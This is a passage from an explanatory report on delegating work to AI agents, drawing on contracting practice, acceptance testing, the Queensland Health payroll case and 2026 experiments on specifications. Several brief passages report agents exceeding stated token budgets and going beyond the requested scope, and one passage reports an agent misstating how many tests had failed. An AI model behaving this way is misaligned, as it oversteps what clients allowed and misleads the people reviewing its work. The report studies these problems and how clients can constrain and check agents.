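Here 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Weights allow a client to accept imperfect work, but they can also let a serious failure pass. Suppose the sales manager gives a weight of 0.5 to including every eligible household, 0.3 to having no duplicate addresses and 0.2 to leaving out people who refused post, with a threshold θ of 0.8. A file that includes everyone who refused post can still score 0.8 and pass. If the weights add up to 1, a criterion is compulsory only when its weight exceeds 1 − θ, so leaving out people who refused post would need a weight above 0.2.

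In the largest of Ye and Tan's four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the average was 34,606. A few problems with very high token use probably account for much of the gap, because the standard deviation without limits was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the average. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems with the limits and 60.0% without them. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems, the limits may still have reduced success. The agents with limits were also told how many tokens they had left, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in token use came from the limits themselves.

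### Schmalbach's pilot

Schmalbach's pilot, from June 2026, tested whether a written delegation contract helps a client judge the work that comes back. It used ten tasks, two of each of five kinds: fixing failing tests, correcting checks on users' input, writing missing tests, reorganising code and updating documentation.

Two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did each task twice, once from a plain request and once from a contract. The contract gave equivalent information about the task and added explicit limits and a list of required evidence. Sonnet then repeated the whole set, which brought the number of matched pairs to 30. Four more runs used the contract with a compulsory report template, for a total of 64 runs.

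Scripts checked each result against held-out tests or similar checks, and compared the changed files with a list of those the agent was expected to touch. For the tasks about missing tests, a script broke the program to see whether the agent's new tests would fail. Three separate instances of Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed every run, for a total of 192 reviews. They saw the request, the changes and the agent's report, but not the contract or the results of the held-out checks. Schmalbach used the median of the three scores for each run.

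| Measure | Plain request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the held-out checks | 100% | 100% |
| Sufficiency of evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Report lists changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Report states known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

Every run passed and no agent changed a file outside its task, so the contract could not improve the work itself. With the contract, the evidence score rose by 0.83 points on average, increasing in 22 of the 30 pairs and falling in none. The gain was larger for Haiku (1.00) than for Sonnet (0.75), probably because Sonnet's reports were already better. Runs with the contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% more time. The reviewers' decisions on whether to accept the work barely changed.

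The agents supplied most kinds of evidence when the contract required them and rarely otherwise. All four reports that used the template had a section on remaining risks, but no report on a plain request or an ordinary contract did. But requiring evidence does not make it accurate. After one plain request, the agent correctly repaired the log-in system but reported that four tests had been failing before the repair, when only two had. Two of the three reviewers noticed the mistake.

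With the contract, scores for staying within scope fell slightly, from 5.00 to 4.87, because some reviewers thought the extra tests went beyond the request. Only four pairs differed, so the drop may be due to chance, but Schmalbach suggests stating in the contract whether the client wants more than the minimum.

The contract demanded the details that the reviewers then rewarded, so part of the improvement in evidence was almost guaranteed. The experiment is still useful because it shows that agents will provide these details with about 12 extra seconds of running time. But Schmalbach did not measure review time, and the reports more than doubled in length, so a human reviewer might have needed more time.

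The reviewers came from the same model family as the agents and may have favored the same kind of report. The tasks were also small and clear, and all came from one repository. The paper has one independent author, Schmalbach, and a Claude model ran the study and drafted the paper. The result needs to be replicated with human reviewers and with tasks that agents sometimes fail.

### Why a written limit does not enforce itself

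The pilot provides no evidence that a written limit keeps an agent within scope, because no agent went outside its scope even without one. A limit on scope binds a contractor partly because a breach can cost the contractor money, but an agent has no money to lose. Ye and Tan add that clients usually create an agent for one task and then discard it, leaving nothing to punish. They assign accountability to whatever allocated the work and the budget, and rely on stopping the agent.

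Ye and Tan distinguish between soft and hard enforcement. In soft enforcement, the agent is told its limits and remaining budget but might exceed them. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in their prompts. A written limit on scope also depends on the agent's cooperation.

In hard enforcement, software outside the agent checks the agent's consumption after each action and stops it when it reaches a limit. This works whether or not the agent cooperates, but the software can stop the agent too late, because a model call's token count is available only when the call ends. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

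Permissions can prevent some breaches altogether. The hospital's agents cannot sign discharge orders if it gives them no means of doing so, and the sales manager's agent cannot change the original customer file if she gives it access only to a copy.

But permissions work only for limits that software can recognise. An agent repairing a log-in system needs permission to edit the log-in code, which also lets it make edits that the repair does not need. Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent that may read patient records and send messages could send a record to the wrong person. Arora and colleagues would therefore forbid dangerous combinations of tools, and require a human or automatic check before the agent changes anything in another system. Unnecessary edits to the log-in code are harder to block in advance, so the client has to look for them in the patch before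 merging it.

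## How much to specify before work starts

A client that specifies more in advance has less to check in the finished patch. But writing a specification takes time, and some of it will be wrong. Clients and human contractors have two standard ways of sharing this risk, and both assume that building the wrong thing is expensive.

### Fixed and flexible contracts

In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the scope and the price before work starts, so the council has to know what it wants by then. If the booking page takes the contractor twice as long as expected, the council pays no more. The contractor therefore has a reason to work efficiently, but also to add a margin for risk to its bid and to deliver no more than the wording requires.

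In a time-and-materials contract, the council pays for the hours worked and can change its mind along the way. It also pays for any overrun, and the contractor earns more if the work goes slowly. A compromise is to pay by iteration. The council hires a team for a few weeks at a set price, looks at the working software, and decides what to build next or whether to stop. According to Fink and Lichtenstein's *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, the type of contract determines the two sides' incentives, how they share risk and how they coordinate.

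Suppose the council has a fixed-price contract and decides halfway through that it wants reminders by text message. Procedures vary, but a change request usually goes like this:

1. The council describes the change in writing and gives the reason, which is that households keep forgetting to put their sofas out.
2. The contractor works out the effect on the price, the dates and the rest of the system. It might point out that the page will now have to ask for a mobile number.
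3. The two sides negotiate. The council can pay for the reminders, drop them, or give up something of similar size.
4. Both sides sign a variation that changes the specification, the acceptance criteria, the price and the delivery date together.
5. The contractor builds the reminders and tests them against the new criteria. Until both sides have signed, it keeps working to the old specification.

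The fourth step prevents a common problem. If an official agreed to the reminders only by telephone, the page could fail its acceptance test for asking for a mobile number that isn't in the specification. But even a small change can take days of staff time, and the council no longer has competing bids to compare the price with.

### Does the type of contract affect the result?

*How do contract types and incentives matter to project performance?*, a chapter from Delft University of Technology, cites two empirical studies, from 1986 and 2010, which suggest no clear or direct relationship between the type of contract and how well engineering projects in general perform.

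A simple comparison of software projects under different contracts would be hard to interpret, because clients do not choose contracts at random. They can fix a price more easily when the job is small and familiar, and such jobs tend to go well under any contract. Fink and Lichtenstein studied how project size affects the choice because software engineers consider size crucial to success, but theories of contract choice had left it out. A client with good technical staff may also be more willing to pay by the hour, because it can tell whether the hours were well spent. If its projects succeed, the reason may be the staff rather than the contract.

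The type of contract can also affect a project's outcome indirectly. *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome* (Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad, 2017) considers both kinds of effect. For example, paying by the hour might lead a client to talk to the contractor more often, and those conversations might improve the outcome. Among eighteen projects by one software contractor, effort overruns were smaller when client and contractor communicated daily. That fits the indirect explanation, but it could also be that people talk more readily when a project is going well.

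Settling the matter would require assigning contracts at random, and few clients would agree to that. Researchers can easily run the equivalent experiment with AI agents by giving many agents the same job with different amounts of specification.

### Leaving technical direction out of the contract

A flexible contract still needs terms that bind the contractor. George Mason University's *Agile Work Statements*, a guide for US government buyers, recommends fixing the process and leaving the features open. The contract contains the price, the period, data rights, a statement of the product's purpose, and repeatable procedures for security, testing and deployment. It leaves out instructions on technical implementation and the ranked list of features.

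The features go into a backlog, a non-binding list that the client's "product owner" keeps in order of priority. Work proceeds in sprints of two to four weeks, and at the start of each sprint the two sides agree on the conditions that each chosen item must meet in its acceptance test. The council would still have acceptance criteria before the contractor built anything, but it would write them a few weeks ahead instead of a year, after seeing residents use the earlier versions.

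The guide's main success story is about repairs rather than software. In 2005 Dell hired FedEx to handle returned hardware under a contract of more than 100 pages, full of supplier duties. FedEx met the terms as written for nearly a decade, but neither company was happy. Two years after they switched to a contract based on shared outcomes, costs had fallen by 42% and scrap by 67%. Advocates of the method chose this single before-and-after comparison, so it shows that the change can work, but not that it usually does.

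The guide's other example is the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter programme, which worked from one-page requirements, issued orders within a week, and had more than 200 requirements in progress at any time. The programme could be this flexible because it had nearly 700 technical staff of its own, whereas a town council may have none.

### Spec-driven development

Many people give coding agents a rough request and correct whatever comes back, a habit known as vibe coding. Spec-driven development is the more formal alternative, in which the user and the agent write a specification first. Osmani (2026), in *How to write a good spec for AI agents*, describes the four stages of GitHub's tool for this, Spec Kit:

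| Stage | What the user supplies | What the agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | What to build and why | A detailed specification of who will use it, how, and what success looks like |
| Plan | Preferred technology, constraints, links to existing systems | A technical plan |
| Tasks | Corrections | A list of small pieces of work that can each be tested |
| Implement | Review of each change | The code |

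The user is supposed to check each document before the agent starts the next. So the user writes little, perhaps a paragraph at each of the first two stages, and spends the rest of the time reading.

The method has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, nearly all of them first added in 2025 or later. They also point out that the idea is old. In the "waterfall" model of software development, teams finished the specification before they wrote any code. These specifications were expensive to write, went out of date as the software changed, and were hard to match to the code meant to satisfy them. A sceptic could reasonably expect the same problems with the new method.

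The reply is that writing a specification no longer takes much effort. An agent can read ordinary language, so nobody has to learn a formal notation, and it can draft the document in minutes while talking to the user. Agarwal and colleagues think this obstacle, which kept most projects from writing a specification first, "may no longer apply".

This answers only the complaint about writing, because somebody still has to read the draft and notice what is wrong with it. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a university software course, notes that this takes more expertise than vibe coding. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed online discussions, and found the same trade-off. Agents behaved more reliably, but planning and review took more effort. Practitioners used the method mainly for new features.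 Many also put details of the code into their specifications, which may help the agent but makes the document go out of date sooner.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends limiting a specification to 1,500 words, or fifteen minutes' reading, and describes a working coding agent generated from a specification of 926 words. It also suggests testing a specification for ambiguity by giving it to two independent builders and checking whether the results behave the same way. This would double the bill with contractors, but it takes only a few minutes with agents. The council could then use any difference between the two booking pages to find the sentence it needs to rewrite.

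### The claimed cost curve

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that the total cost of delegating to an agent follows a U-shaped curve. Suppose the horizontal axis shows how much the client specifies. The total is then the sum of two costs:

total cost = cost of writing and checking the specification + cost of finding and correcting mistakes

A client who specifies nothing spends no time writing but has to make repeated corrections. A complete formal specification leaves little to correct, but writing it takes longer than it saves. The total time is lowest where one more minute of specifying saves one minute of correcting. Very long specifications may even increase correction time, because the agent has to work out which paragraphs are current requirements and which describe code that somebody has since replaced.

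The article also argues that how much to specify depends on the work. Predictable jobs, such as converting data, call for more specification. So do jobs that pass from one agent to another, because the second agent may receive the first one's misunderstanding as an instruction. Exploratory work calls for less, and the client should set limits but leave the outcome open.

All of this is plausible, but it rests on judgement. The article contains no measurements of either cost.

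### Experiments that vary the specification

Several experiments from 2026 measure parts of the curve. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people trained in requirements one of two small programming tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting. Everyone used ChatGPT-4o and received the same short description. The three groups of 24 differed only in what they had to write before starting. Participants also predicted how well their programs would do on 33 hidden tests.

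| What participants had to write first | Hidden tests failed, on average | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | +23 points |
| Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints, assumptions | 19.7 | +6 points |
| A longer template that added forbidden behaviour, edge cases, rules for ties, and properties that must always hold | 11.4 | −22 points |

The short template barely helped, while the longer one cut failures by 47%. The longer template also made people too pessimistic about their programs instead of too optimistic, which is the safer mistake for a client deciding whether to accept a program.

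The result is tentative. The difference between the groups was highly significant in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusted for the task, the longer template's advantage was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test, perhaps because the tests partly relied on plausible rules missing from the description. Participants also worked with an old model in a chat window, so an agent that runs its own tests might do better with less specification.

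Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, reduced the specifications of 51 programming tasks in four steps, from full descriptions with examples to little more than function names. The share of tests a single agent passed fell from 89% to 56%. When two agents each wrote half of the program without seeing the other's work, the share fell from 58% to 25%. This supports the claim that shared jobs need more specification, although Chacón Sartori had deliberately told the two agents to store data in incompatible ways. When given the full specification, a third agent that merged their work did as well as the single agent.

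The kind of information that is missing matters as well as the amount. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, an unclear goal cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. Unclear background information made them use about 66,600 more tokens. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. This is the worst case for a client, because the finished work looks fine even when it violates the constraints.

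A sentence or two about limits can be more useful than pages about features. No agent went beyond the request in Schmalbach's pilot, but *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which some did. They did so in 17.1% of runs without a closing block that stated what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in none of the runs with one. Qu and colleagues' pilot used 76 pairs of harmless scenarios and one model.

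Two other experiments suggest that more detail often helps little. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five repairs to existing software, each described in twelve ways. Cutting a full specification to a bare statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average (90% credible interval 5.1% to 58.7%) but had no credible effect on how often the agent succeeded. However, four of the five repairs succeeded at least 98% of the time, so a fuller specification could do little to raise the success rate, and the agent could look in the existing code for what the description left out.

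An average run cost only 12 to 56 cents, depending on how long the model was set to think, so the full specification saved roughly 3 to 17 cents. A client who spends ten minutes writing it just to save tokens loses money.

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found that detail can mislead models. They made details vaguer or removed them in two sets of programming problems and tested ten models. The changes fixed about four solutions for every ten they broke on problems with very short descriptions, but fixed as many as they broke on problems with long descriptions. One model chose the wrong method for planning a route, apparently because it associated a stated maximum road length with a different problem. It found the right method once the maximum was removed.

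These experiments give fair support to the left side of the curve, where a client who specifies too little gets more errors, but weaker support to the right side. Nobody counted the hours the client spent writing and reviewing, so the position of the curve's lowest point is still a matter of judgement.

### Asking first

A client can write a short specification and let the agent ask for the rest. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 100 tasks modelled on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to build the software with no further help. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks, and the weakest did so on 39%.

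Misunderstanding explained only some of the failures. In a separate run, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, so it could often explain a requirement correctly and still fail to deliver the software. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 480 tasks. Agents did best when they had complete requirements from the start. Those that had to ask for missing requirements made up only part of the difference, because they did not reliably apply the answers in the program.

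### When a wrong version costs minutes

Under both kinds of contract, a wrong build is a serious loss. If a contractor spends three months on a booking page that residents cannot use, somebody has to pay for that work. An agent's wrong version may cost less than a dollar, so the council can use one to find out what it needs. It could have an agent build a rough page on Monday morning, put it in front of ten people who usually telephone, and learn by lunchtime that several have no email address. An official might never think of that, even after a week of writing specifications. The council would then throw the page away and keep the new requirement.

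This works only for faults that somebody notices. The council would learn nothing about email if it showed the page to its own staff. Checking also takes time, which limits how many versions people can learn from. The *AM-Bench* result also suggests that a client should specify constraints from the start rather than leave them to trial and error. A missing feature is usually obvious in a first version, but a broken constraint, such as a page that stores residents' addresses where anyone can read them, may not be.

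Actions that nobody can undo also need to be specified before work starts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes tests of five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks drawn from real incidents. The tasks took place in running computer systems, and the instructions varied in clarity. When the instruction did not make clear which system or file it meant, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behavior. A client can't count on an agent to become more careful as the stakes rise, so the client has to name the target exactly or list the actions that need approval first, as Osmani recommends for changes to a database's structure.

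The sales manager's catalogue mailing involves both kinds of work. She can have the agent produce the mailing file five times from a copy of the customer list and learn from each attempt what she forgot to mention. She needs the full set of criteria before the file goes to the printer, because she cannot recall catalogues once they are mailed.

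## Acceptance testing: how delivered work is accepted or rejected

Acceptance criteria protect a client only if someone checks the delivered work against them. Most deliveries meet some criteria and miss others, so the client and contractor need a procedure for deciding which faults are acceptable, who fixes the rest, and when the contractor gets paid.

### A formal procedure

The UK Government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023) contains such a procedure for large public contracts. It is part of version 2.1 of the government's *Model Services Contract* template, which the Department for Work and Pensions used for a contract in May 2025. The current version is 2.2A, from September 2025. The main changes the government listed for version 2.2 cover matters such as procurement law, security and payments for delay, but not testing, although the testing procedure may have changed in smaller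 ways.

The template would be far too heavy for the council's booking page, but the page still makes a convenient example:

1. The two sides agree on a test plan. For each test, the plan names the requirement, the acceptance criteria, the timetable and the procedure for a retest. The client can't unreasonably withhold approval, but the contractor has to include the client's reasonable requests.
2. The contractor checks the page itself, and submits it only if it is reasonably confident that the page will pass. If the page depends on another deliverable, such as a database of addresses, that deliverable needs its own certificate first.
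3. The contractor runs the tests. The client's witnesses can record faults, write a report of their own, and ask to see a repair working before anyone marks the fault as closed.
4. The contractor delivers its final test report within five working days, and the two sides agree on a severity level for each fault.
5. The client issues a certificate, issues a conditional one, or refuses.
6. The contractor repairs what failed and submits it again. The client can recover the reasonable extra cost of the retest.

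The fourth step largely determines the fifth. The table gives the schedule's five severity levels in shortened form, with an invented fault for each.

| Level | Effect of the fault | On the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can recover from it: a crash, corrupted files or lost data | Each new booking erases the one before |
| 2 | Something is unusable, missing or harmful to another part, with no practicable workaround | Residents of flats cannot book, and staff cannot enter their bookings either |
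| 3 | Similar effects, but with a practicable workaround | Full slots stay open, but staff can close them by hand |
| 4 | Something works incorrectly, but there is a simple workaround and no effect elsewhere | The calendar opens on the wrong month |
| 5 | A minor problem that needs no workaround | The confirmation email contains a spelling mistake |

Faults at levels 1 and 2 are "material". For the other levels, the test plan sets a maximum number of faults. When the page reaches a payment milestone, there are three possible results:

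- **No material faults, and the others within the maximum:** the client must issue the milestone certificate, provided the contractor has an adequate plan for the remaining faults. The contractor can then send its invoice.
- **No material faults, but too many lesser ones:** the client may issue a conditional certificate, normally after the two sides have agreed on a repair plan.
- **Any material fault:** the client must refuse the certificate. The failure counts as a default, and the contractor has to follow a formal process for putting it right.

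The maximum matters because forty small faults can make a page as useless as one large fault. Even when the number of small faults is within the maximum, the client may treat their combined effect as exceeding it. A certificate does not end the client's right to reject the work later.

The weak point is the distinction between levels 2 and 3. Two faults can do the same damage, but only one blocks payment, because somebody believes staff can work around the other. People make this judgement late in the project, when most of them want to finish.

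### Queensland Health

*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) describes a client that gave up its acceptance criteria one at a time. Chesterman, a retired judge, led the public inquiry into a payroll system that IBM built for the health department of the Australian state of Queensland. The department had to replace its old system, LATTICE, because the supplier had announced that support would end in mid-2008. IBM and the state spent about a month defining what the new system had to do, and never agreed on a full list of requirements.

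The test plan used four severity levels. Level 1 was a "showstopper", level 2 covered major failures, including any incorrect pay, level 3 covered faults with a workaround, and level 4 covered appearance. IBM had to repair all level 1 and level 2 faults from earlier tests before the system could enter acceptance testing, and all those found during acceptance testing before the system could leave it.

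| Date | What happened to the criteria |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | The third phase of acceptance testing began with numerous level 2 faults unrepaired. The project board agreed to disregard severity levels and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before the launch. |
| July 2009 | The two sides moved a number of level 2 faults to level 3, and a briefing on the change gave no reason beyond their agreement. |
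| September 2009 | The fourth phase began with 11 level 2 faults outstanding. |
| December 2009 | A contract change allowed level 2 faults to remain if there was a plan for managing them. The same change deemed the system to have passed. |
| January 2010 | The test manager reported that 26 known faults at levels 1 and 2 remained. |
| March 2010 | The system went live. |

Testers recorded 2,422 faults over the four phases. IBM objected that raw numbers were misleading, and the test manager, Brett Cowan, agreed that about a fifth of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. But he pointed out that the tests had covered only 60% of the pay situations that would arise in practice, so the other 40% probably contained undiscovered faults. He gave the state a choice between delaying the launch for a full system test and accepting an unknown number of faults in live use. David Manfield, an expert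 witness, told the inquiry that he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

The managers had reasons for going ahead. They feared that LATTICE would collapse and leave about 78,000 people unpaid. One board member put the cost of delay at A$1 million a month, and the staff were exhausted. Manfield also accepted that a project can legitimately lower a fault's rating if it documents the decision and has a workaround, though somebody still has to repair the fault. But he summed up the managers' attitude as "Plan A or die". Chesterman objected that nobody calmly compared the danger of keeping LATTICE with the danger Cowan had described, or looked hard enough for ways to keep the old system running.

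After the launch, many employees received too much pay, too little or none. The department eventually got a working system, but it needed about 1,000 people to process the fortnightly pay. Chesterman cites an estimated eight-year cost of A$1.2 billion. IBM's original contract, which was supposed to cover many more departments, was for A$98 million. Chesterman found that the software's faults contributed materially to the problems, though they were not the only cause.

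The workarounds explain part of that workforce. Each one could look reasonable to managers considering it alone, but Manfield thought that their number was itself a risk and that nobody had assessed it. The British rule on combined effects addresses this problem, but only if the client is willing to use it.

The two sides also disagreed about what a fault was. IBM wanted to count only failures to meet requirements the department had communicated. Cowan had payroll experts run realistic cases, such as a nurse who works overtime, and recorded a fault whenever the pay came out wrong. IBM's approach was verification, while Cowan's was closer to validation. Chesterman sided with Cowan because tests based on IBM's incomplete list would have missed many faults that affected pay.

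The testing was independent, since Cowan worked for an outside firm, and he reported what he found, but he had no power to stop the launch. The people who could change the criteria also had to meet the deadline. When client and contractor both want to finish, a rule they can change by agreement restrains neither of them. A client could reduce this danger by requiring someone outside the project to approve any relaxation of the criteria.

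### When the contract sets no procedure

In the United States, the law supplies default rules for the sale of goods. They come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted in some form. Three of its sections cover much the same ground as a British testing schedule:

- **Rejection (section 2-601):** if the goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract", the buyer may reject all of them, accept all of them, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest.
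- **Acceptance (section 2-606):** the buyer accepts by telling the seller, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect, that the goods conform or that it will keep them anyway. It also accepts by failing to reject them effectively after such an opportunity, or by treating them as its own property.
- **Revocation of acceptance (section 2-608):** the buyer can undo an acceptance if the defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to that buyer. It must also have had a good reason for accepting, such as a reasonable belief that the seller would repair the defect, a defect that was hard to find, or the seller's assurances.

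Rejection is less drastic in practice than section 2-601 suggests. The seller often has a right to correct the defect, especially if the delivery date has not passed, and a different rule applies to goods delivered in instalments. The buyer also has to reject within a reasonable time and notify the seller.

Acceptance therefore weakens the buyer's position. Before acceptance, the buyer may be able to return the goods for a small defect. Afterwards, it must pay the contract price and prove any breach, and it can return the goods only if it shows a serious loss of value. It can still claim damages for a smaller defect if it tells the seller about it within a reasonable time.

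These rules apply to software only if a court treats it as goods, which the Code defines roughly as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court decided that software on a disk qualified, much as a musical performance becomes goods when sold on a compact disc. An Indiana court had held in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986) that a client who hires a programmer to design a system for its particular needs is buying skill rather than goods, as a patient does from a doctor. When a contract includes both goods and services, courts usually ask which part predominates.

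A standard program that a client buys outright is more likely to fall under the Code than a booking page that a contractor writes for one council. Software used over the internet is even harder to bring under the Code, because the client may never receive a copy. Where the Code doesn't apply, a client generally cannot reject the whole job over a trivial defect. A client who wants the right to reject custom software for particular faults should write it into the contract.

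### Deemed acceptance and hidden defects

Without a deadline, a client could delay payment for months by not deciding whether to accept the work. Many contracts prevent this with deemed acceptance, a rule under which work counts as accepted if the client starts to use it or does not reject it within a set time. A typical clause might give the council ten working days to reject it.

A deemed acceptance clause is fair to the contractor, but it means a client can accept work without deciding to, even by doing nothing. If the council's only tester is on holiday for those ten days, the booking page is accepted untested. If the council opens the page to residents early because the telephone lines are jammed, that may count as acceptance on the first morning. At Queensland Health, by contrast, the two sides had to sign a contract change to deem the system accepted.

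Even a careful tester will miss some defects. A hidden defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not reveal, such as a booking page that fails only when the clocks change. Under section 2-608 of the Commercial Code, a buyer can revoke acceptance because of a hidden defect, but must do so within a reasonable time after they discovered it or should have discovered it. If a client skips an easy check, a defect that the check would have revealed may not legally count as hidden.

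In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system behind automated penalties for people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a law professor at his own university. The book did not exist. Rudge found about twenty errors in the report, including other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

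Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosing that its staff had used an OpenAI language model. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors, but language models are known to invent references. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Anyone who looked up the sources could have found these errors, and an assistant with a library catalogue could have found several in a morning. "Every cited work exists and supports the sentence that cites it" would have been a good acceptance criterion. It would not have tested whether the recommendations were sound, which is harder to check and presumably what the department was paying for.

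The department could at least ask for a refund, because a contractor had used the model rather than one of its own employees.

### Using the procedure for an agent's work

The sales manager can use a short version of the British procedure for her mailing file. Before the agent starts, she writes down the checks and rates the faults they might reveal. Any change the agent makes to the customer file is a level 1 fault. A catalogue addressed to someone who refused post is level 2, because she cannot get it back once it is posted. A missing postcode is level 3, since an assistant can look it up, and she decides to accept up to twenty of these. Odd capital letters are level 5.

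If the sales manager waits to rate the faults until she sees the file, she will probably be rating them on the afternoon before the printer's deadline. But she can get another file in minutes, whereas one of the managers in Queensland thought that starting again would take two years. She therefore has little reason to move a fault from level 2 to level 3.

Retests need more care, however, and the manager should run every check again after each repair, not just the one that failed. An agent asked to add twenty postcodes might rebuild the whole file and leave out households that it had included correctly the first time. Cowan called it "astounding" that IBM had changed a great deal of the payroll system's code over a year of acceptance testing without repeating a comprehensive system test. The automated checks take little effort to repeat, but the manager's two samples of 200 households take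 up an assistant's time whenever the file changes.

Conditional acceptance is much less effective with an AI agent than with a contractor. A contractor with a conditional certificate has agreed to a repair plan and can be held to it, but an agent has no obligation once its run has finished. If the manager accepts a file with twenty missing postcodes, she takes over the job of finding them.

Deemed acceptance, by contrast, is easy to create by accident. A client might let an agent change live files directly, or set up software to merge any patch that passes the automated tests. The work then takes effect unless somebody objects, and they may have only a few seconds to do so. Under the Commercial Code, a buyer gets a reasonable opportunity to inspect before silence counts as acceptance. But someone who prompts an agent is mostly paying for an online service, so the Code may well not apply.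 The client has to create that opportunity by holding the work back until somebody has inspected it.

### Delegating only what somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose deciding how work will be accepted before it begins. Under their rule, contract-first decomposition, a client delegates a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting the task into smaller ones until available checks can verify each one.

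Parts of the booking page suit this rule well. One automated test can confirm that a slot closes after ten households, and another that the email goes out. The rule also forces the client to think about checking while the task can still be changed. If the department in Australia had applied the rule, checking the references would have been a separate task with a clear pass or fail.

The objection is that much valuable work does not split this way. Whether elderly residents can manage the booking page depends on the wording, the layout and the order of the questions together, so tests of the parts cannot settle it. The same is true of an argument, a design or a piece of research. A policy report could recommend the wrong thing even if the client had verified every reference and calculation in it.

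Splitting work also depends on good checks for each piece. In May 2009 the Queensland government accepted IBM's report that it had finished testing the parts of the payroll system and the connections between them. Testers then recorded about 2,000 faults in the next two phases of acceptance testing. The case shows that sign-off on the parts can give little assurance. It does not prove that sound parts can make an unsound whole, because Cowan suspected that the earlier tests had been inadequate.

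Tomašev and colleagues recognise the difficulty, noting that a highly subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, usually needs a human to express preferences over several rounds of feedback. They also allow for open-ended research, but only with a highly trusted worker or expensive human oversight. This makes the rule less absolute, but the client still has the same problem with the work that is hardest to judge.

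The rule seems right for irreversible actions, which a client should not delegate without being able to check the outcome. It is too strict for drafts. A client loses little by asking an agent for ten logos and throwing away nine, even though no test could determine which one is compelling. But the client does need to know beforehand who will judge the result and how long that will take.

### The Remote Labor Index

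*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole jobs, and people decide whether the results are acceptable. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the work the freelancer delivered. The freelancers' work took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were about 29 hours and $630.

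An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, so people can apply the standard fairly consistently even without a list of criteria.

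In the first results, from October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate at 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and small pieces of web code.

A basic acceptance test would have caught many of the failures. Some files were corrupt or empty, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. A script could catch faults like these before a person reviewed the work. Other faults needed a person to spot them, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The most common complaint, which applied to nearly half of the rejected work, was that the quality was too low for professional work.

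These scores are a year old and are weak evidence of what current agents can do. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the freelance-style tasks in *SWE-Clar*, but the results are not directly comparable because *SWE-Clar* covers only software and uses fixed tests, while much of the Remote Labor Index is visual work that people judge by eye. An agent could improve faster on the first kind of work than on the second.

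The Remote Labor Index is also stricter than an ordinary job in that its evaluators accept or reject a single delivery, with no conditional certificate and no retest. If a freelancer's first video was too short, the client would normally say so and receive a longer one. An agent can revise its work within minutes, so a client who can describe what is wrong may get acceptable work on the third attempt, having mainly spent time watching the first two.

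## Who writes and runs the tests

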